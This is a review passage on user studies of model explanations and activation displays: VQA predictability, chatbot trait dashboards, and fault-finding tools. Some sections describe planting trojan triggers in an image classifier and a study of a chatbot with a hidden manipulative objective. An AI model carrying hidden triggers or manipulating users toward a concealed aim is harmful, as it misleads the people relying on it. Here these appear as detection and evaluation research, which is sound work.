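The harm does not depend on people anchoring to their own guess about the model, because it appeared even when nobody made such a guess. The evidence that information overload caused it is weaker. The message that drew attention to the odd layout also told people to use it, which would probably have lowered their estimates whatever the original cause. Two coefficients and a constant are also not much information. The visible arithmetic may instead have made the total look justified. The experiments can't rule this out, because the researchers did not record where people looked or how they reasoned.

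The researchers had used the coefficients to see that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they designed the trap apartments accordingly. They were looking for inputs on which the formula would fail, whereas the participants were trying to price apartments. Displaying the coefficients can evidently help with finding a model's flaws but hinder people who are using the model to make estimates.

### Learning from the model's past answers

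*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how much people can learn about a model just by watching it, a question raised by the practice examples in the apartment experiments. The model was a neural network that answers questions about photographs, a task known as visual question answering (VQA). It had some regular quirks. When asked the colour of a small object, for example, it might name the main colour of the whole picture.

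Each of 280 crowdworkers got one question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 photographs. Some predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 photographs, people in the feedback groups learned after each prediction what the network had done. Everyone then made predictions for the other 50 without feedback.

| | Will the network be right? | What will it answer? |
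|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 58% (always "right") | 31% (its usual answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 63% | 21% |
| People with feedback | 76% | 51% |

People predicted the network's answers much better after seeing fifty examples. They were about 20 percentage points more accurate than a rule that always picks the network's most common answer to their question, so they had learned more than just that answer. They also noticed that the network was bad at counting people and answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime".

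The researchers then showed some people attention maps, which marked the parts of the photograph and the words of the question that the network weighted most. Others saw heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind an answer. A third display was a bar chart of the network's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers left unlabelled. No display produced a statistically significant improvement, whether people saw it with feedback, without feedback, or only during training.

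This is weaker evidence against the displays than it sounds. The study divided its 280 people among at least ten combinations of task and display, so groups averaged at most 28 people, and it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Asking the same question 100 times also favours feedback, because what people learn from one photograph applies directly to the next.

Some of the displays may also have contained little to learn from. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict when the network would fail. One that used only the top five confidence values, which the bar chart showed, was right 61% of the time, hardly better than always predicting that the network would be right. Another that used the probabilities for all 1,000 possible answers reached 81%, so the bar chart left out most of the useful information. The Grad-CAM heatmaps were more informative, since a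 classifier that combined them with the question reached 73%, although it had far more examples to learn from than any participant. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

Later studies of heatmaps are a little more encouraging. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people predicted an image classifier's output significantly more accurately when they saw saliency maps (another name for input heatmaps), but they were still right only 60.7% of the time. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of such maps, found mixed results. In some studies the maps had no effect on accuracy, and in at least one they helped with some images and hurt with others. So the 2018 study doesn't show that heatmaps never help. But heatmaps only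 show which parts of an image influenced the network's output, not how the network used them.

### Explanations in words

Fluent text might be easier to use than a heatmap, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They used explanations that a language model wrote about its answer, so the experiments don't directly test displays of activations. They are useful here because they measure people's responses to right and wrong answers separately.

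In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Each student answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation of it, either in words or as a heatmap. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

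In a larger experiment, the researchers assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. Each student got ten hard puzzles. Four of the groups had help from an AI, which was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. The researchers counted a recovery when a student rejected a wrong AI answer and found the correct one.

Students who saw a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors (about 13 of 80), compared with 37.5% (about 30 of 80) for students who saw the probability it gave to each option. Across the four groups with AI help, the differences in recovery were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for these puzzles. Each system made its own mistakes, and some may have been easier to spot than others.

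Even if the difference is real, it had little effect on overall accuracy. Students with explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 75.8% for students with probabilities. Combining each group's two figures gives an accuracy of 57.0% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities.

The pattern reversed in a further experiment, in which 80 students worked on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's written explanations recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 35.0% for those who saw its probabilities and 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. The explanation group also accepted more of its right answers than any other group. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with the 60% they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer. The paper reports the same test result for recovery and for accuracy,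 so one is probably a misprint, but separate comparisons support the advantage in accuracy.

The reversal has several possible reasons. An argument in words is easier to check against a question in words than against a pattern of shapes. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT, because the model often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities. The task, the AI systems and the quality of the explanations all changed at once, so the experiments can't show which of these mattered. But the results make it hard to defend a general claim that fluent explanations hide errors.

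### Why better prediction need not mean fewer missed errors

To catch a model's mistakes, a person needs some idea of the right answer as well as what the model will do. Anyone can see whether a photograph shows rain, so a person who knows that the VQA network nearly always answers "no" can tell when it will be wrong. Most people can't judge the price of a Manhattan apartment so easily. They could work out from the two visible coefficients how the model would value a bathroom, but not what buyers would pay for it. In the puzzle experiment, students without AI help solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so many students who doubted a wrong AI answer probably couldn't have found the right one.

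Relying more on the model helps or hurts people's estimates depending on whether the model is right. Suppose someone always goes halfway from their own estimate to the model's. For an apartment that sold for $1.7 million, they would have guessed $1.3 million and the model predicts $1.7 million, so going halfway cuts their error from $400,000 to $200,000. For the two-bathroom apartment that sold for $649,000, they would have guessed $800,000 and the model predicts $1.2 million, so going halfway raises their error from $151,000 to $351,000. A display that makes people follow the model more closely will therefore look helpful on a test made up mostly of ordinary cases, even if it makes the model's rare large errors harder to correct.

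People often use their own confidence to decide when to follow the model. In the experiment with 27 students, students whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. How well this strategy works depends on how accurately people judge their own ability.

The model's probabilities can be a better guide, but people may not make full use of them. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the puzzle answers of students who had seen the probabilities. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top probability was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the same answers, so the rule needs testing on new people.

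## What happens when chatbot users are shown the model's internal state?

The questions about apartments, photographs and puzzles in those experiments all had right answers. People who chat with a language model often have no right answer to check its replies against. They ask for advice or comfort, and form an impression of the chatbot from what it says. Two research groups tried to give these users more information by displaying a reading of the model's activations beside the conversation. One group showed what the model had inferred about the user, and the other showed the chatbot's likely personality.

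### The chatbot's guesses about its user

A model's answers can depend on what it has inferred about the user. Somebody planning a holiday might get cheaper suggestions because the model inferred from their wording that they had little money, and the reply would not show this. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner to make such inferences visible. It uses probes to read the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social status, and shows them on a dashboard next to the chat. Users can also change an estimate and see how the answers change.

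Nineteen people tried three interfaces: an ordinary chat window, one with the dashboard, and one with a dashboard they could adjust. After six turns of conversation, the four guesses on the dashboard were right 78% of the time on average. That is impressive for so short a conversation, but if each guess had an independent 78% chance of being right, all four would be right for only about 37% of users.

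These users could spot the dashboard's mistakes immediately because they knew their own age and education. Their trust in the chatbot rose when the dashboard described them correctly and fell when they found that the chatbot gave stereotyped answers.

The fall in trust seems reasonable, since participants had found a real fault. The rise is harder to justify, because a correct guess about a user's age is evidence that the probe works but very weak evidence that the chatbot gives good travel advice. The study also had no behavioural measure of judgement. It did not test whether the dashboard made participants better at predicting the chatbot's answers or picking out the biased ones.

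*The Illusion of Control* (2018) found in an experiment that viewers were more satisfied with their social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. None of TalkTuner's three interfaces had dummy controls, so its results for the adjustable version can't separate the benefit of real control from the pleasure of having something to adjust.

### How to turn a trait into a direction

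The second display describes the chatbot itself. Many people now make their own chatbot companions by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried to show these people, before they began to chat, what personality their prompt would produce. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and presented the study at a 2026 conference on user interfaces.

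Their method starts by finding a direction in the model's activations for each trait. For empathy, another language model wrote five pairs of opposite system prompts, such as an instruction to show compassion and genuine care paired with an instruction to be detached. It also wrote 40 situations, such as a close friend losing their job. Llama responded to every situation under every prompt, which gave 400 responses. A third model rated how much empathy each response showed, and the researchers discarded responses that did not match their system prompts.

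They then averaged the activations over all the tokens in each response, averaged the results separately for the two kinds of response, and subtracted one from the other:

*b* = average activation for empathetic responses − average activation for unempathetic responses.

The result, *b*, is a list of numbers as long as the activation. It gives the direction from the unempathetic responses towards the empathetic ones.

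To score a user's system prompt, the researchers run it through the model and record the activation *a* at its last token. They then project *a* onto the trait direction, which means measuring how far it extends along the arrow:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖.

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖*b*‖ is the length of the arrow. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If *b* = (3, 4) and *a* = (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. If *a* = (−2, −1), the score is −2, which counts as unempathetic.

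Finally, the researchers rescale the scores to run from −1 to 1, with the ends set at the most extreme scores they got from prompts written to be extreme. They do this for eight traits: empathy, sociality, encouragement, humour, formality, toxicity, sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree) and hallucination (a tendency to make things up). The user sees a sunburst chart, a ring of wedges in which longer wedges mean stronger traits. Each trait has two wedges, one for each end of its scale, so a score of −0.3 on empathy appears as 30% "unempathetic" and 0% "empathetic".

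Karny and colleagues checked the scores on 25 new prompts per trait, which a language model had written to express the trait at levels from 1 to 5. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores (*R*²) for five of the traits, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same test to choose which layer of the model to read. They also noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

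A bigger limitation is that this test compares the scores with the instructions in the prompts, not with how the chatbot behaved afterwards. A chatbot instructed to be truthful can still invent facts, so even a perfect *R*² would not prove that the chart predicts behaviour.

### Eighty people design a companion

Eighty people in the United States each designed a chatbot to provide emotional support. They wrote a system prompt, predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait, and rated their trust in it and their confidence that they could predict unintended behaviour. Then 42 participants saw the sunburst chart for their prompt, while the other 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could rewrite the prompt at any time. Afterwards, they rated their trust and confidence again.

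| Average result | Without chart | With chart | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | .783 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 | .452 |
| Satisfaction with the character (of 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | .315 |
| Trust in the chatbot afterwards (of 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | .042 |

People with the chart revised their prompts no more often than people without it. The two groups' final chatbots had similar scores on every trait, and the groups were similarly confident in predicting unintended behaviour. But people with the chart reported higher trust at the end, and they rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

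The lack of revisions doesn't prove that people ignored the chart. Most reasonable prompts for an emotional-support chatbot will produce something acceptable, and after the chat both groups said they had largely got the character they wanted. Somebody who looks at the chart, sees nothing alarming and leaves the prompt alone may have used the chart well. Karny and colleagues suggest that the chart might have more effect in a harder task, in which users must avoid a particular dangerous trait.

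At least one participant got a useful warning from the chart. They had asked for truth and honesty, noticed that both had little weight in the chart, and then caught the chatbot stating something false. The chart is meant to work this way, but this is a single anecdote, and the scores measured hallucination worse than any other trait.

### The misjudged traits

The study's most quoted result is that people misjudged 11 of 15 traits. The researchers left out a sixteenth, "toxic", because it never registered for anyone's prompt. On average, participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the work, Pataranutaporn describes this as a blind spot.

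Participants predicted the traits before they saw the chart and did not predict them again afterwards. The study therefore did not measure whether seeing the model's internal state made their predictions more accurate.

These may also not all have been mistakes about the chatbot's personality, because the researchers compared the predictions with the internal scores, not with the chatbot's behaviour. If a participant expected an honest chatbot, the score indicated a less honest one, and the chatbot then gave honest answers for ten minutes, the researchers would still have counted the participant as wrong. For hallucination, the intended level explained only about a third of the variation in the scores, so the participant's guess might well have been more accurate than the score.

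Even if the scores are accurate, participants' ratings may not be comparable with them. Participants rated each trait from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted these ratings to the scores' scale, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a participant rates empathy at 8, which converts to 0.6, and the chart shows 0.3. The researchers would count this as an overestimate. But 0.3 means 30% of the highest score that an artificially extreme prompt produced. The participant had no way of knowing this and may have meant only that the chatbot would be very kind.

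People were better at ranking prompts by score than at predicting the scores themselves. Their predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 traits, and the correlation for empathy was 0.68. This suggests that they understood quite well how their wording would affect the scores, and that their errors were mostly in where they placed their answers on the scale.

The number 11 also overstates the number of separate errors, because each rating covered two opposite traits. Anyone who overestimated their chatbot's honesty automatically underestimated its sycophancy. Honest and sycophantic, funny and serious, and casual and formal account for six of the 11 misjudged traits but only three of the ratings.

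### Whether the chart raised trust

The abstract of *Neural Transparency* states that the interface significantly increased user trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The group shown the chart already reported somewhat more trust before seeing it, though not significantly more (*p* = .193), so some of the gap measured afterwards may have already existed. The change in each person's trust from before to after did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = .437).

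The difference in final trust was also the only one with a *p*-value below .05 among seven survey comparisons that could have shown an effect of the chart. If the chart had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 30% chance of at least one such result. The comparisons were related, so the true chance is probably lower, but *p* = .042 is still not strong evidence.

In the interview, Pataranutaporn treats the increase in trust as real and concludes from the unchanged designs that "transparency alone is not enough". The conclusion is sensible, but the results are also consistent with the chart having no effect on either designs or trust.

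### Reassurance from explanations that explain nothing

A display could plausibly raise users' trust without informing them. In the placebo experiment on retirement benefits described earlier, people were equally satisfied with real and empty explanations. Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested trust more directly in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended food with a real explanation, an empty one, or none. People trusted the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. But each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a considerable difference in trust.

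Bad explanations can lower people's trust in an AI. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Some saw bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had made its prediction. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who got no explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

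These results are easier to reconcile if an explanation's effect depends on whether people can tell when it is poor. Anyone can see that a classifier has highlighted an irrelevant part of a picture, and most people have opinions about pop songs that they can judge an explanation by. Users of the food prototype may have had less basis for judging. The sunburst chart is an extreme case, since users have no way to check what the model's activations indicate about its empathy. TalkTuner's users could check the dashboard against their own lives, and their trust went down as well as up.

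A display of internal computation might also appeal to people because it seems scientific. Pataranutaporn compares the sunburst chart to a brain scan, and psychologists have studied how mentioning the brain affects people's judgement of an explanation. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by a good explanation or a circular one. Some of the explanations also contained irrelevant neuroscience. According to the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, this addition made the circular explanations, but not the good ones, more satisfying to people without training in neuroscience. Students in an introductory neuroscience course responded similarly.

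Scurich and Shniderman (2014) write in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that most attempts to replicate this finding, and a similar one about brain images, had failed. But Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins later found the effect again. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that in their experiment, irrelevant neuroscience raised people's ratings of explanations, especially bad ones, even though experts thought it made the good ones worse. The effect did not depend on length or jargon.

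Scurich and Shniderman offer a different account, in which neuroscience gives people a respectable reason to keep an opinion they already had. In their experiments, people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study and judged the study to be sound when its result agreed with their beliefs, but rated the same study poorly when the result went against them.

Both accounts could apply to the sunburst chart. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that the neuroscience in Weisberg's experiments was irrelevant mainly because it restated the description in neuroscientific terms. Similarly, a user who writes "be warm and kind" and then sees a long wedge marked "empathetic" is mostly seeing their own instruction repeated, with the added authority of a measurement. Participants had also designed the chatbots themselves, so a chart that showed plenty of empathy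 and no toxicity would have been the result they hoped for.

This is speculation, because Weisberg and colleagues measured how satisfying people found explanations in psychology, not how much they trusted a chatbot. A better test would show some users the correct chart and others a chart calculated from a stranger's prompt. If trust rose equally in both groups, the content of the chart could not be the reason.

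### Scores that change during the conversation

In a later, larger study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested 246 people with a bigger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits. The trait scores tracked the requested trait levels much more closely than before, with an *R*² of at least 0.90 for every trait. The new display could also update after each message. It recalculated the chart from the activation at the end of the user's message, plotted how a trait had changed over time, and flagged the largest change.

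Everyone first chatted with a bot for ten minutes without a display. For a second chat, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and 80 to the updating display. Before and after each chat, participants rated all six traits from −10 to +10. The researchers measured how far these ratings were from the internal scores.

People who saw either display gave ratings modestly closer to the chatbot's average scores during the conversation than people who saw neither (*d* = −0.36). The updating display brought ratings closer to these averages than the fixed chart did (*d* = −0.32, *p* = .037), but not when the researchers used the scores at the beginning or end of the conversation instead. The benefit was mostly limited to a chatbot told to be bold and willing to role-play, whose scores varied more than an ordinary assistant's.

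This is a clear improvement on the first study, because participants gave their ratings after seeing the display. But the researchers used the displayed scores as the correct answers. Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not just read off the answer, since they had to judge the whole conversation. That is true of the exact average, but anyone who watched the empathy score stay below zero for ten minutes could tell that the average was negative. The experiment shows that people can read the display and remember roughly what it showed. This helped them judge the chatbot only if the scores describe its behaviour correctly.

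After a first ten-minute chat without the display, people's ratings of the chatbot were further from the scores than before the chat. The average error, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the ordinary assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. In the earlier experiment on questions about photographs, by contrast, watching a network's answers made people much better at predicting what it would answer. The researchers conclude that seeing a chatbot's replies doesn't teach people about its underlying behaviour. But the replies may have taught people how the chatbot behaved, and the scores may have measured something else.

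One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. P224 paid little attention to the display, explaining that they could tell from the replies whether the bot was honest or toxic. They found it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. But the model's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the researchers count P224's rating as a large error, although they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive.

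P224 missed an important warning if the scores reveal a coldness that would eventually affect the chatbot's advice. Otherwise, P224 was right and the display was misleading. We can't tell from the study which is true, because nobody independently rated how empathetic the chatbot's replies were. Three people checked only the test prompts, and they mostly agreed with the intended trait levels.

In another case, the scores matched what the user noticed in the replies. P146 saw only the fixed chart, which showed a slightly empathetic assistant, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The scores, which P146 could not see, had turned sharply negative once the conversation moved to personal finance. A chart that never updates can therefore become wrong as a conversation changes.

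The larger study did not replicate the earlier finding on trust. Trust rose in the group without a display, by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale (*p* = .014), and so did people's confidence that they could predict the chatbot (by 0.41 points, *p* = .046). Neither rose among people with a display. Karny and colleagues suggest that the displays protected people from overconfidence, but the *p*-values are for changes within the group without a display, so they don't show that the groups changed by different amounts. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that this kind of chart reliably makes people trust a chatbot more.

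### Measuring more than trust

People may trust a display for better reasons if they can experiment with the model. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight participants first saw which internal components had contributed to a model's prediction, and could later turn components up or down and watch the prediction change. At first, two participants expressed strong trust, saying that the explanations were plausible and coherent. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. Everyone did the two stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of the shift. Having better reasons for trust also doesn't guarantee that people will judge the model better.

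Researchers need to measure users' behaviour as well as their trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked claims in a language model's answers about research papers to supporting evidence, but did not show the model's activations. The 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface (*d* = 0.44), but how much they relied on its text did not change significantly.

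In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective for advice. For some of them, the interface highlighted manipulative wording in the replies, named the tactic and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. The people who saw these warnings shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those who didn't. They also rated the chatbot as less reliable and less ethical.

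This effect is much larger than any in the studies of internal displays, and it concerns something more important than a trust rating. Part of it may come from being told that the chatbot could be manipulative, since the comparison group got no warning. And because every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, people who distrusted all of them would have done as well as people with good judgement. The experiment would need to include some honest chatbots to show whether people with the display could tell them from manipulative ones.

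## Do views of a model's internals help people find its faults?

Most people in the experiments so far were using a model or chatting with it. Developers and testers instead look for its faults, as the researchers in the apartment study did when they designed their trap apartments. Experimenters often plant a fault, because knowing what it is makes it easier to measure whether a display helps people find it.

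### Hidden triggers in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 "trojans" in ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers from the two-photograph tests. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. The researchers planted the trojans by briefly retraining the network on pictures that included a few with false labels, such as pictures of forks labelled as cicadas. Four triggers were small patches pasted into the picture, such as a smiley emoji. Four were textures applied to the whole picture, such as elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as the fork. The patches and textures produced the intended wrong answer 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects 31% to 43%. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so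 a standard test would have given little sign of the trojans.

Nine methods then produced pictures meant to reveal each trigger. They all started from the wrong answer, such as "cicada", and searched for what produced it. Some made adversarial patches, which are image fragments that an algorithm adjusts until pasting one into a photograph makes the network answer "cicada". Another, SNAFUE, looked for ordinary photographs that produced activations similar to those of such patches. For the two methods that showed internal neurons, the researchers doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, picked the ten that most increased the network's score for "cicada", and made a synthetic image of what each responded to.

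One thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from a different method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose which of eight options the pictures resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

On average, no single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time. SNAFUE and two kinds of adversarial patch worked best. The group that saw the results of all the methods did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. None of the methods generally worked for the texture triggers.

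The views of internal neurons did worse than synthetic images made for the output neuron that represents "cicada". Casper and colleagues suggest that the network probably recognises a fork through a pattern across many neurons, so no single one shows it clearly, and that several of the ten neurons displayed may have had little to do with the trigger. This is one of the few direct comparisons between showing people a model's internals and showing them what drives its output. But the displays covered only single neurons, so the result may not hold for features from a sparse autoencoder.

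The study had no comparison group that answered the questions without pictures. The researchers chose wrong options that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning, but people forced to choose may still favour the right option for irrelevant reasons. The researchers suspect this happened with one method, TABOR, whose pictures looked like random noise. The scores may therefore overstate how much people learned from the pictures, much as elimination inflated scores in the two-photograph test.

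The task was also easier than real debugging, where a developer may not suspect a fault at all. The methods started with a known wrong answer to investigate, and the participants chose the trigger from eight options that included the right one.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in an experiment, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious correlation is a shortcut that works in the training data but has no real connection to the task. For example, a network might learn to judge a child's bone age from a hospital's tag on the X-ray if the tag appears mostly on younger children's X-rays.

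The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they took images without the signal that it had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and calculated

spurious score = images that switch to the signal's class ÷ all images tested.

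A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class.

Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three displays, which included a heatmap made with a method called SmoothGrad and a ranking of the training images by their influence on a prediction.

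The third display, TCAV, is the closest to the tools in this report because it uses activations. A person collects images that contain some concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a probe to tell their activations apart from those of other images. This gives a direction *c* in the activations, much like the trait directions behind the sunburst chart. TCAV then calculates

*S* = *g* · *c*,

where *g* records how the network's score for a class changes with each number in the activation. If *S* is positive, moving the activation towards "hospital tag" raises that score.

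The table shows the median ratings.

| Display | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues found that only people who were shown TCAV results and knew what kind of fault to look for rejected the faulty model. They concluded that none of the displays was effective for people who had not been told what to look for.

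That conclusion is right if success means rejecting the faulty model, but the median ratings are a little more favourable to the displays. Among people who had not been told about possible signals, those who saw a heatmap or TCAV gave the sound model a median of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while those who saw only the predictions gave both a 4. The heatmaps and TCAV may therefore have made people more hesitant about the faulty model. People who saw the influential training images gave both models a 3, so those images did not help in the same way. These medians are rough, however. People who had been told about possible signals and saw only the predictions rated the faulty model higher than the sound one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

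TCAV helps people confirm a fault but not discover one, because it tests only the concepts that somebody has thought to collect images for. When the researchers left the hospital tag out of the concepts they tested, the scores for the other concepts looked much the same in sound and faulty networks. Heatmaps have a similar limitation, since they can highlight the tag only when a developer looks at an image that contains it and at the class associated with it.

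Heatmaps can also seem to confirm a suspicion that is wrong. The researchers compared heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The four heatmap methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for faulty dog-breed classifiers, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for sound classifiers shown the same tagged images. The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network was ignoring it, so a developer who suspected the tag would have found apparent evidence against a sound model. The methods did better on the hand X-rays, where the faulty networks' maps matched the ideal one more closely than the sound networks' maps did. They hardly detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

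### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Many of those 200 participants had little experience with machine learning, so professionals might do better. Kaur, Nori and colleagues had already tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a model that predicted from US census data whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, along with charts of how each input affected the predictions. Six had a generalised additive model, which can be plotted in full because it adds up a separate curve for each input. The other five had a more complicated model with SHAP charts. Neither display showed a neural network's activations.

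The data and the questions contained six problems. The researchers asked about each one in turn and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

| Problem | People who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
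| Data from 1994 used to judge current incomes | 10 |
| Too few examples to suggest improvements | 8 |

The participants noticed 2.5 problems each on average. The two that most people noticed hardly required the charts, since anyone who knows that the data are from 1994 can see why they might be out of date. The participants noticed the four problems in the data themselves only 11 times out of a possible 44, although the questions pointed them to the right inputs. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the suspicious jump at age 38, didn't know the reason, and decided that it "makes sense" because the chart clearly showed it.

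Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw genuine charts. The others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. This second group was less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the charts' content completely. But they rated the explanations as equally reasonable, were no more likely to voice suspicions, and were just as willing to deploy the model.

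Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% of people could accurately describe what the score on its axis meant, and around half misunderstood it entirely. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

The study shows that professionals can feel confident about a display while missing faults it could have helped them find. It does not show that the charts made the data scientists worse at finding faults. Everyone in both parts of the study had charts, and the data scientists might have noticed even fewer problems with only the raw data.

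### From suspected concepts to thousands of features

These three older studies tested displays for image classifiers and models of tabular data. Developers have since supplemented those displays with features and attribution graphs for language models. Researchers continued to debate the older displays for a while. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to measure whether an explanation can reveal an unknown shortcut, and concluded that some explanations may be effective.

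Sparse autoencoders could in principle remove the main limitation of TCAV, because they find features without anyone naming a concept in advance. An unsuspected shortcut might appear among those features, but a person would still have to notice it among thousands of others, many with doubtful labels. Three recent tools are meant to make features like these easier to use, and their designers tested them on small groups of people.

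### ELIA and the gap between novices and experts

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a website for people who find interpretability tools too difficult. The site analyses OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. One page shows heatmaps of the input, another compares a prompt's activations with those for different kinds of task, and a third shows an attribution graph. A second AI model takes each chart as input and writes an explanation of it.

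Eighteen undergraduate computer science students spent about an hour with the site. They rated each page and answered three multiple-choice comprehension questions about it. Students who were new to language models scored 95% on average, those with some experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the system reduced barriers to understanding.

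The scores don't support that conclusion, because no students answered the questions without the site, or with the site but without its written explanations. If novices would have scored 94% and experts 99% with the charts alone, the written explanations added almost nothing. The gap between novices and experts could even disappear because a confusing display made experts understand less, for example if their scores fell from 90% to the 70% that novices were already scoring.

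The most likely alternative explanation is that the questions were easy. Novices missed about half a question out of nine on average, so experience could barely have raised scores. With only 18 people, a correlation of 0.30 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The lack of a significant result therefore doesn't show that experience was unimportant.

In the interviews, students often relied on the facilitator for context, which may explain some of their success. They also found the main attribution graph overwhelming, even though it drew from only 512 features per layer and was much simpler than the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

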